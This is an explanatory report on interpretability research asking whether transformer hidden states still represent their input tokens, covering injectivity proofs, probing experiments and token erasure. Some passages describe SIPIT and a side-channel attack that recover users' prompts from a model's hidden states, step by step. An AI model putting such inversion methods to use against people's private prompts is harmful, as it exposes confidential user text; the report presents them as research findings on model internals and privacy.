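# Do transformer positions keep the meaning of their input tokens?

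## What a position holds and what the persistence assumption claims

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them in a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. They read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A token's place in the input is its position. After each layer, every position has one vector, called a hidden state.

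Researchers who study the inner workings of transformers usually name a hidden state after the input token at its position. If the fifth token of a sentence is "Mary", they call the vector at position five "Mary" at layer two and still at layer forty. This is convenient, but some of this research tries to determine whether a model is deceptive or otherwise unsafe, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict. Whether the label is right depends on how a transformer updates its vectors.

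### From token to residual stream

Before any layer runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, the small open model used in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), has six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model copies that row into the token's position. This row is the hidden state at layer zero, so labelling the position with its input token is correct at this point.

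*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model looks up each input token in the embedding table once, and no later layer repeats the lookup. Many models supply word-order information again at every attention layer, but they don't do the same for the token's identity.

Each layer then adds two vectors to the state at every position. With h(t, l) for the hidden state at position t after layer l, the update is:

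h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + attention output + feed-forward output

In the common design that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, the attention block runs first, on a rescaled copy of the states, and the model adds its output to h(t, l). The feed-forward block, a separate small network, then runs on a rescaled copy of the new sum, and the model adds that output to the sum as well. After L layers, the state at position t is the token's original embedding plus L attention outputs and L feed-forward outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

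The token's embedding remains one of the terms in the sum at every depth, which is the best architectural reason to expect the token to persist. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and that embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, so later additions need not overlap with them. But this leaves most of the vector free for other information. They avoid the older name "embedding" for the stream's vectors partly because they believe space in the stream is often reserved for tokens other than the present one. They also saw hints that some components delete information by writing its negative. The update rule therefore allows a transformer to preserve the token but doesn't require it to.

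### Attention is the only route between positions

The feed-forward block applies the same function to each position separately, so its output at position five depends only on the vector at position five. The same is true of the rescaling steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally describes this division, in which only attention transfers differences from one position to another.

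Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For a position t, a head computes a weight for every position s that it may draw on. These weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is then:

output at t = sum over s of weight(t, s) × W × state at s

Here W is the head's own matrix, which determines which part of the state at s the head copies and in what form. The attention output in the update rule is the sum over all heads. This report calls this movement of information between positions "mixing".

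Mixing between positions compounds from layer to layer. In the first layer, a head that attends to position three copies information about token three, because the state there contains nothing else. By the second layer, that state also includes information from neighbouring positions, and a head that attends to it may copy that information instead. A large attention weight on a position deep in the network is therefore a weight on whatever information has accumulated there.

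Without attention, every hidden state would be a fixed function of its own token, so labeling a position by its input token would be valid at every depth. But the model would be nearly useless because it couldn't use context, which requires combining information from different positions. Elhage and colleagues work through the simplest case, a model with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

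Language models that generate text use causal attention, which sets the weights on all positions to the right of t to zero. Position t therefore draws only on itself and earlier positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) expresses this mathematically by writing the state at position t as a function of tokens 1 to t only. The restriction allows a model to be trained on predictions at all positions of a text at once, without access to the tokens it is predicting.

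In a causal model, no position before t contains any trace of token t, so if the model erases the token's identity from position t, it can recover that identity there only by guessing from the context. In models such as BERT, which learn to fill in blanks rather than continue text, every position draws on the whole sentence. Several well-known results about persistence come from BERT and do not necessarily apply to the causal models behind today's chat assistants.

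### A state that must become a prediction

The model uses the last hidden state at each position to predict the next token. It rescales the state, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities, as in the equations of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026). In the sentence "John hates parties", the vector at position two starts out representing "hates" and should end up as a good forecast of "parties".

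Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, describe how the running sum carries the current token forward while training pushes the state toward a different token, so the state has to shift from one to the other at some point in the network. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had already found, in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, that language models lose information about the input token with depth as information about the output forms. In BERT-style models, information about the input token decreased and then recovered in the top layers, with the context supplying what was missing.

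Voita and colleagues also pointed out that each state has a second function, which is to supply the information that later positions will need. After the last attention block, no other position can use the state, so only its prediction still matters. In the middle of the network, the two functions compete for space in the same vector. A description of the state at a position therefore has to specify the layer.

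### The persistence assumption and three claims inside it

The persistence assumption is that the hidden state at a position still represents the token that entered there. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, state it as "Token identity persists across layers" and reject it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already listed cases where researchers relied on it without justification.

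The trouble is the word "represents", which runs together at least three claims:

- Recoverability: some decoder can work out the input token from the hidden state at its position.
- Own-token share: a large fraction of the hidden state comes from the token at that position, as opposed to the context.
- Causal location: the position is one where changing the hidden state changes the model's output in the way under study. For a question about John, that would mean the model's answer depends on the state at "John".

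A token can be recoverable from a hidden state even if only a small part of the state encodes it. Suppose a hidden state consists of 1,000 numbers, and ten of them are enough to tell every token in the vocabulary apart. A decoder could then identify the token every time while the other 990 numbers encoded context, and the own-token share would be tiny.

A large own-token share does not guarantee recoverability either. If two tokens have almost the same embedding, a decoder may confuse them even when the state comes almost entirely from its own token. Jaiswal and colleagues compared pairs such as "their" and "there" in otherwise identical sentences. In a model with a billion parameters, the distance between the two hidden states stayed near zero through most of the layers. Because the distance was not exactly zero, a precise enough decoder might still separate the states, but a rough one would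 not.

Neither of the other claims settles the question of causal location. A decoder shows that information is available in a state, but the model may never use it.

### Where is the fact about John?

Suppose a causal model reads "John hates parties, Mary loves them" and is later asked how John feels about parties. The sentence resembles the test sentences in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). We assume that each word is one token and that nothing comes before "John". Where does the model store the fact that John dislikes parties?

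| Position | Token | What its state can depend on | Could it contain the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | John | No |
| 2 | hates | John hates | Only that John hates something |
| 3 | parties | John hates parties | Yes |
| 4 | , | John hates parties, | Yes |
| 5 to 7 | Mary loves them | everything up to that token | Yes |

The position called "John" cannot hold the fact, because it cannot draw on anything to its right. If "hates" becomes "loves", the state at position one stays exactly the same at every layer. Yet this position is ideal on the other two counts. Its own-token share is total, since no other token can influence it, and no context obscures the name from a decoder.

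Position one can still affect the answer. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes the same causal-order argument about names and values that come later, but adds that the earlier state can serve as an address. The state at "John" might carry a marker meaning "first person mentioned", which the model also attaches to "hates parties" later and uses to match the two. Interfering with the state at "John" could then disrupt the answer, even though no decoder could find John's opinion there.

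Position three is the first that can contain the whole fact, and its state may well still identify the token "parties". Position four is a comma. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather sentiment about the preceding phrase at commas and use it later. If that happens here, a researcher who goes by token labels would skip an important position, and a decoder that reports "comma" there would be correct but miss what makes the position important.

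The hidden states at "Mary loves them" may contain John's attitude as well as Mary's, by analogy with a result in *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026). Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with one of 15 traits, and trained classifiers on the hidden states at the full stops. The classifiers could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait quite well, using largely separate directions of the vector. But when the model answered direct questions, such as whether anyone in the story was tall, it used only the information at each character's own tokens. It used the copies at the next character's tokens for other tasks, such as working out who came after whom. So a model may answer a question without using the information at a position, even when a classifier can easily decode it there.

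### Where the assumption enters

Attention maps are the most visible example of relying on the persistence assumption. They show a head's weights as lines between words, such as from "them" back to "parties". The weights actually connect hidden states, so the lines describe relations between words only to the extent that the assumption holds at that layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines input attribution methods as those that estimate which parts of the input most influenced an output. At the input layer, these methods don't need to assume persistence, because the vector at each position is the token's embedding. Researchers rely on the assumption when they apply the same calculation to hidden states in later layers and report the result as the importance of a word.

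A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Each position has its own state, so they have to choose which to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives two common choices, the last token or an average over the response. Two widespread uses of probes rely on different assumptions about how information mixes between positions. A probe for whether a word is a noun relies on the state still being about that word, while a last-token probe for whether an entire program is correct relies on a single position having collected information from all the others.

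Steering means adding a vector to hidden states during a run to change the model's behaviour. Adding the vector only at "John" to change what the model says about John assumes that this position is a causal location for that behaviour. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the resulting change at the output need not resemble the added vector, because every later layer computes its additions from the altered state through nonlinear functions.

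These methods give different kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues treat attribution and probing as more correlational methods that help find where relevant information resides. They say researchers need targeted interventions to check, for example, whether a probe's detection of deception is a false alarm. Mislabeling a position causes problems for both kinds of method, but an intervention at the wrong position may visibly fail.

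### Two opposite answers

Researchers disagree about whether the assumption holds. Brunner and colleagues argued that tokens in BERT stay largely identifiable, with exceptions in the later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) went further in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, arguing that hidden states determine the entire prompt. Abdelhalim and colleagues maintain the opposite, that a token's identity fades with depth until the state is a blend that no longer corresponds to any one word.

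The first view is mostly about recoverability and the second mostly about own-token share, so they conflict less than they seem to. Brunner and colleagues reported both high identifiability and strong mixing in the same paper.

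## Proofs: what the architecture guarantees about recovering the input

The strongest result in favour of recoverability comes from Nikolaou and colleagues. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they prove that for almost every setting of a causal transformer's parameters, the map from prompts to last-position states is injective, meaning that no two different prompts give the same state. This guarantee covers every token of the prompt equally, so it gives little support to the persistence assumption, which is about a position keeping the meaning of its own token.

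### The theorem and its conditions

Write r(s; θ) for the final state at the last position when a model with parameters θ reads prompt s. With probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s'; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s'. The theorem has these conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite. Every layer has at least one attention head, and every state consists of at least four numbers.
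- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Exponentials qualify. The activation function ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between zero and one.

The condition on components is mild. All 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic activation functions. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), extends the result from the final layer to each layer separately.

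### Why collisions are exceptions

The proof fixes two prompts and varies the parameters. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)‖²

The function h(θ) is the squared distance between the two states, and a collision means h(θ) = 0. Every component of the model is analytic, so h is too.

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, the polynomial x² − 1 is zero only at two points. So finding one setting of the parameters at which the two states differ is enough to show that they differ at almost every setting.

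Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights by hand that give two different prompts different vectors at the last position. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the construction sets all the layers to zero, so that the embedding passes through unchanged, and uses different vectors for the two tokens or positions. "John hates parties" and "John loves parties" need another construction because they have the same length and both end in "parties". For such prompts, one attention head is tuned so that the last position puts nearly all its attention weight on the first mismatch and copies information from it. The guarantee about earlier tokens therefore depends on attention moving information between positions.

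There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. A random initialisation therefore produces no collisions with probability one.

Training for any finite number of gradient steps does not undo this. A step could move a whole region of ordinary parameters onto the collision set only by flattening it, which can happen only where the determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of the parameters and is positive when they are all zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. The parameters therefore still have a density after the step, and the same argument applies to each later step, including steps on small batches of data.

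### Rounding and the collision tests

Computers store parameters with limited precision, so only finitely many settings are possible. A finite set has measure zero, which means the proof does not strictly apply to any model that exists. Von Strauss acknowledges this and also says that the proof does not cover gradient clipping, a common training technique.

Some prompts to Llama-3.1-8B must collide, meaning that they produce the same state. A state consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,255 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, however, and collisions matter in practice only if they occur among texts that people might actually use.

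Nikolaou and colleagues looked for them in 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This gave about 5 billion pairs. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶ and found no collisions at any layer they tested. The closest pairs were well above the threshold:

| Model | Smallest distance, first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
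|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They also tested the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

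The distances in the table grow with depth, but Von Strauss found that the states also get longer in deeper layers of Llama and Qwen models. The separation stayed roughly flat when divided by the states' average length, so the larger distances don't mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

Whether rounding causes collisions depends on how coarse it is and whether it is applied to the weights or the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead and found none at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. This makes sense, since a model with rounded weights can still produce states with finely spaced values, whereas a 4-bit state has only about 16 levels for each number. Von Strauss also proves that rounding cannot cause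 a collision if the step between levels is smaller than the smallest distance between two states divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each state.

### SIPIT: recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues use the theorem to build an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at a single layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the prompt is "a b", and an attacker has a copy of the model and the states at both positions.

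1. The state at position one depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each result with the observed state. Only "a" matches.
2. The state at position two depends on both tokens, and the attacker now knows the first. The attacker runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" matches.

The number of runs is at most the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary, which is six here. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the limit is about a million. SIPIT needs far fewer because it uses gradient descent to choose which token to try next. Each step adjusts an artificial embedding to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and SIPIT then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.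 Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. With a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or about 270 tokens, per position.

The algorithm also tolerates noise in the states, as long as the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

SIPIT recovers each token by rerunning the model on the correct prefix plus a candidate token and checking whether the resulting state matches the observed one, so it never works from an isolated state. An attacker who had only the state at position two would have to test nine two-token prompts instead of three, and each further token would multiply that number by the size of the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that starts from a single state, but it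 uses a separate decoder trained on 2.68 million prompts and aims to recover the prompt's meaning, without guaranteeing the exact words.

### How hard recovery is in practice

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski tested a slower method similar to SIPIT. Like SIPIT, it adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent, but it converts the embedding into a real token only once per position, at the end of the search. It then tests the nearest tokens in order and keeps the first that reproduces the observed state.

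The method was tested on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small for ten-token web texts. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 gradient steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. However, 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so part of the improvement comes from a search that is closer to brute force. On 100 prompts of the same kind, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the 10,000-candidate version of the other method.

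The failures were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the failures to the embeddings of common tokens, which lie so close together that a small error leads to the wrong token. But they report counts of failures rather than rates, and common tokens also have more chances to fail.

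The method's behavior after a mistake is more relevant to the persistence assumption. After the method chose one wrong token, the mismatch between predicted and observed states jumped and kept growing at later positions. The observed states there were perfectly accurate, but the method was comparing them with states computed from the wrong prefix. If each state mainly recorded its own token, one early mistake would affect the comparisons at later positions much less.

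### Identifying a token is not the same as representing it

The theorem implies that the state at position t identifies every token from 1 to t, the first as surely as the last. Nikolaou and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The last token is always "lazy" and the model always predicts "dog", yet the last-position states all differ, which can only be due to the Wikipedia passages. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two of these states is 6.2.

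*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the model's output probabilities are also injective. The probabilities for the word after "lazy" would then identify the whole prompt, though we wouldn't call them a representation of "lazy".

An earlier theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which Nikolaou and colleagues discuss, is a closer match to the persistence assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved, only for models at random initialisation, that if two prompts differ at position t, the states at position t differ as well. Even this theorem establishes only that the token makes some difference to its state, and the difference may be tiny.

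Injectivity doesn't make a token easy to read, either. A good cipher gives a different output for every message, but the output looks like noise without the key. Likewise, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated a decoder must be, so it doesn't imply that a linear probe will work. Von Strauss's measurements also suggest that some differences get harder to detect in long prompts. For the hardest pairs, the distance between states per changed token shrank as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models.

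Recoverable information may also be useless for prediction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example with two biased coins. One lands on A 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The best prediction of the next toss depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, so the chance of another A is 68% after AAB, ABA or BAA. A transformer trained on such sequences would almost surely give these three histories different states, so the order of the tosses could be recovered, although an ideal predictor would not need it.

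*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives evidence from trained models that a state can keep prompts distinguishable after losing most of its value for prediction. Bell took the last-position state in a middle layer and found the 128 directions in which small changes most affect the prediction. Keeping only these directions preserved roughly as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would, so the prompts were still distinguishable. But in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the predictions shifted by 5 to 10 nats, a unit for the divergence between two probability distributions. Removing the same 128 directions and keeping the rest shifted them by at most 0.2 nats. In the GPT-2 family the pattern reversed, and for the larger models Bell warns that a different data sample gives a different set of directions. The choice of directions is therefore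 uncertain, but the main finding is clear.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a probe cannot fail for lack of information. But injectivity also makes a successful probe weaker evidence. If every state identifies the whole prefix, it contains every property of that prefix, so finding one of them is informative only if the probe is simple.

### Information at one position and in the whole layer

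The information about a token at its own position, measured in bits, can rise with depth. Voita and colleagues saw this in the top layers of a BERT-style model, and they point out that it could not happen for all positions in a layer taken together.

The states of one layer, taken together, fully determine the states of the next. Computation cannot add information about the input, so the total can only stay the same or fall. A single state is different because the model computes it from several states in the layer below:

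information about token t in h(t, l+1) ≤ information about token t in all states at layer l

The limit is set by the whole layer, so the state at position t can end up with more information than it had before.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At some layer of a model with hand-picked weights, position one contains the first token, and position two contains only whether the tokens are equal. Position two alone gives no information about the second token, since "equal" is as likely with a 0 as with a 1, but the two positions together determine it. In the next layer, an attention head copies the first token to position two, and the feed-forward block combines it with "equal" or "different" to recover the second token. Position two's information about the second token has then risen from zero bits to one.

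Voita and colleagues' estimates can rise and fall between layers even though, by the theorem, a causal model's state almost surely identifies its token at every layer, so the exact information stays constant. They grouped similar states into clusters before estimating the information, so differences within a cluster didn't count. A layer can therefore lower the estimate by shrinking the difference between two tokens' states, or raise it by enlarging a difference that was too small to detect. The information recovered in the BERT-style model plausibly came from the context, but we can't rule out from the curve alone that the model amplified a faint trace already present at the position.

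## Decoding experiments: can the input token be read back?

Researchers can usually read the input token back from the hidden state at its position, but this gets harder in deeper layers, especially in models that predict the next token. The injectivity theorem guarantees only that some decoder exists, while experiments show how simple that decoder can be. This matters because most interpretability methods use simple decoders, such as linear probes.

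### A learned map for BERT

Brunner and colleagues tested the persistence assumption because they had found three common practices that relied on it without justification:

- Attention maps that present links between hidden states as links between words.
- Methods that add up the attention a position receives over many layers or heads, although the position may contain a different mixture in each layer.
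- Probes for properties of a word that ignore how much of the word is still in the state.

They ran 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, 21,723 tokens in all, through a BERT model with 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. For each layer, they trained a map g that takes a hidden state and tries to reproduce the vector that entered at the same position. A nearest-neighbour lookup then turned the result into a guess:

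guess for position i = the position j whose input vector is closest to g(state at i)

The guess is correct if j = i. The lookup searched only the input vectors from the same example, and the map was not trained on the test examples.

Brunner and colleagues first tried the lookup without any map, comparing each state directly with the input vectors. The states stayed close to their own inputs up to layer 4, and then accuracy fell steadily. With a linear map, the lookup still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer. A nonlinear network did about as well.

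The best results came from comparing only the angles between vectors, which suggests that BERT stores a token's identity mostly in the direction of the state. Maps trained to recover a neighbouring token did much worse. A position's own token is therefore easier to recover from its state than the tokens next to it, as the persistence assumption predicts.

### Why distance from the embedding misleads

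Many researchers compare a hidden state with its token's embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Low similarity doesn't show that the token's identity is gone. Suppose the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer rotates every state by 90 degrees:

| Token | Embedding | State after the layer | Similarity to own embedding |
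|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

A direct lookup would now label the "cat" state "dog", but a linear map that rotates the states back identifies both tokens perfectly. A token can be recovered as long as its states can be told apart from those of other tokens, however far they all move from the embeddings.

BERT's encoding of token identity changes across layers. When Brunner and colleagues trained a map to identify input tokens at layer 1 and applied it to later layers, its accuracy fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained at layer 12 identified 94% of tokens there and generally did better on earlier layers.

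A plausible explanation for this asymmetry is that late states contain more context, so a map trained on them has to use directions that context changes little. Context has changed those directions even less in earlier layers. A map trained at layer 1 doesn't have this constraint and may use directions that later fill with context. Whatever the cause, a researcher who trains a decoder at one layer and applies it at another can mistake a change of encoding for a loss of information.

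### Why 93% is a generous figure

The lookup covered only 58 tokens on average, instead of BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also included position embeddings, so a map could identify a token partly from its position. Brunner and colleagues point to earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but even rough positional information would help narrow down 58 candidates.

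BERT's training also encourages it to keep input tokens recoverable. BERT learns by reconstructing a random 15% of the tokens in a text. Training replaces most of these with a mask or a random token but leaves about a tenth of them unchanged. Nothing in the input distinguishes these unchanged tokens from the other 85%, which BERT isn't scored on, so it helps to preserve every input token at its own position. A causal model is trained to predict the next token instead, so the 93% figure may not hold for causal models.

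### How the training objective shapes forgetting

Voita and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by training the same six-layer architecture on translation, next-token prediction and filling in blanks. They used the same training text and initial parameters for each task.

The training objective therefore explains why the estimated information about the input token fell steadily in the next-token model but recovered in the top two layers of the fill-in-the-blank model. The estimate fell much less in the translation model, whose top layer has to pass information about which words to translate to a separate decoder.

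Such estimates are unreliable for large vectors, so Voita and colleagues checked them with a second test. They chose 100 words and collected 1,000 states for each from different sentences. They added 9,000 states of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, which for "is" included "are", "was" and "were". If a state is mostly about "is", its nearest neighbours should be other "is" states. The share of neighbours with the same word followed almost the same curves as the information estimates. The four forms of "to be" blended in the next-token and translation models, while the fill-in-the-blank model separated them again.

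The second test uses no learned map, so it has the same weakness as a direct lookup. Two "is" states may be far apart because their contexts differ, even if a decoder could identify "is" in both. The test shows that token identity stops dominating the state, which is closer to a claim about how much of the state comes from its own token than about whether that token can be recovered.

The comparison between objectives is still informative, because changing the objective altered the states much more than changing the random initialisation did. Voita and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that untrained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, preserve the identity of input words better than trained ones do. They attribute this to the lack of any pressure on an untrained network to discard information. On this account, training leads a model to discard the input token's identity because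 storing it takes up space that could be used for prediction.

### Erasure at the end of words and names

In larger causal models, forgetting depends on where a token falls within a word or name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. At every layer, they trained five linear probes to identify, from a single hidden state, the token at the same position, each of the three before it, and the one after it. The probes chose from the whole vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama-2 and 128,000 for Llama-3), so their task was much harder than the lookup for BERT.

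On ordinary text, the probes gradually became less accurate at recovering the current and previous tokens in deeper layers, and more accurate at predicting the next one. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and found it both in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2 answered correctly and at the ends of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles. Accuracy declined much less at the first and middle tokens of a name.

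When a name was a single token, the probes recovered the preceding token almost every time, so the loss seems to come from combining several tokens rather than from being a name.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces of a word or phrase with a representation of the whole. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means much alone. A causal model also can't determine the meaning before the last piece, since "Space" could begin "Space Needle" or "Space Station". If this is right, the label "Wars" is least accurate at the position where the model first identifies the film "Star Wars".

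### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for finding sequences that a model treats as one unit. For a token at offset i from position t, they define the drop as

δ(t, i) = probability the probe gives the correct token at layer 1 − the same at layer 9

The score adds the drops for tokens inside the sequence and subtracts the drops for tokens before it. The subtraction penalises incomplete sequences: if the state at "g" loses "Cal", then "g-ary" is probably only part of a unit. For "Calgary", which Llama-2 splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the terms are:

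| Position | Token two places back | Token one place back | Own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | outside, subtract | outside, subtract | not used |
| g | outside, subtract | Cal, add | not used |
| ary | Cal, add | g, add | ary, add |

The score is the total divided by the number of terms, which is 1 + 2n for a sequence of n tokens, so seven here. If each of the four drops inside the word is 0.8 and each of the three outside is 0.1, the score is (3.2 − 0.3) / 7, or about 0.41.

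The score is a weak detector of words and names. Feucht and colleagues used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and kept the multi-token segments that occurred more than once. For Llama-2, 44.9% of these segments were words or names, but they included less than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. For Llama-3, only 5% of the segments were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". These may also be units for a model with a larger vocabulary, but there is no agreed list of such units to check them against.

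### What a failed linear probe can show

A linear probe can fail even when the input token is recoverable, because it looks for one direction per token. Suppose the model represents "Star Wars" and "Cola Wars" with two unrelated vectors. Anyone who knew both vectors could infer that the last token was "Wars", but there might be no common "Wars" direction for the probe to use.

A probe may also fail for lack of training data. Feucht and colleagues trained theirs on 428,000 tokens, an average of about three examples for each entry in Llama-3's vocabulary. They checked whether names were too rare in the training text and found that name and non-name sequences were about equally rare. The probes at the earliest layers had the same amount of data and did much better on the same tokens, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain the drop.

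The failure shows that the direction identifying "Wars" in ordinary text no longer identifies it at the end of "Star Wars". This is a problem for researchers who use that direction to interpret the state. It may also matter within the model, because an attention head copies information through a linear map and would fail to copy the token's identity if that map relied on the same direction.

Successful probe results also need careful interpretation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label assigned to each word form. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, was close to zero. They conclude that the probes relied mostly on surface correlations and did not find a strong representation of the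 base form.

This result weakens the persistence assumption less than it seems to, because a probe can predict a random label for "walked" only by recognising "walked". High accuracy on the control task is therefore evidence that the word form is recoverable, although it doesn't show that the model groups "walked" with "walk".

### Word identity in newer models

Li and Subramani compare the widest range of models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. In English, linear probes identified a word's base form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, and accuracy fell with depth in every model family. It fell less in causal models with more than five billion parameters than in smaller ones. Probes identified grammatical features such as tense and number with about 90% accuracy at all depths. In late layers, a linear probe may therefore still detect that a word was a past-tense verb without being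 able to identify which verb.

The decline was sharpest in BERT and its relatives. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 93% that Brunner and colleagues found, because the tasks were different. Li and Subramani's probes had to pick the right base form from all those in a large corpus, while Brunner and colleagues' lookup only had to pick the right token from one short passage. The first task requires a far more precise trace of the word, so a recovery rate means little without the number of candidates.

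Two further results support the view that training causes the forgetting and that the residual stream limits it. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on the base form was highest at early training checkpoints and tended to fall as training continued. In middle layers, probes on the full residual stream, which carries the original embedding forward, reached about 60 to 90% accuracy, compared with 20 to 40% for probes on the attention output alone.

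Li and Subramani caution that the base form has many more possible values than tense or number, and that rare words account for most of the errors. Part of the contrast between words and grammar may therefore arise because the base form is harder to decode.

### Contextual collapse

In TIDE, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that forgetting the input token can harm the model. They use the term "contextual collapse" when two tokens in similar contexts produce nearly identical states. This happened with "their" and "there", with years such as 1847 and 1849, and with drug names such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The states moved apart only near the end of the network, and those for the numbers stayed close even there.

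They also prove that a feed-forward block can't fully repair a collapse. Let δ be the distance between the two states, C the distance that the task requires between the two outputs, and L the most that the block can stretch any distance. Then for at least one of the tokens,

error ≥ (C − Lδ) / 2

Suppose two states are 0.01 apart and the block can stretch distances at most tenfold (L = 10). The outputs are then at most 0.1 apart, so if they should be 1 apart, the error is at least 0.45. A block with a larger L could separate the tokens, but it would also amplify every other small change in its input.

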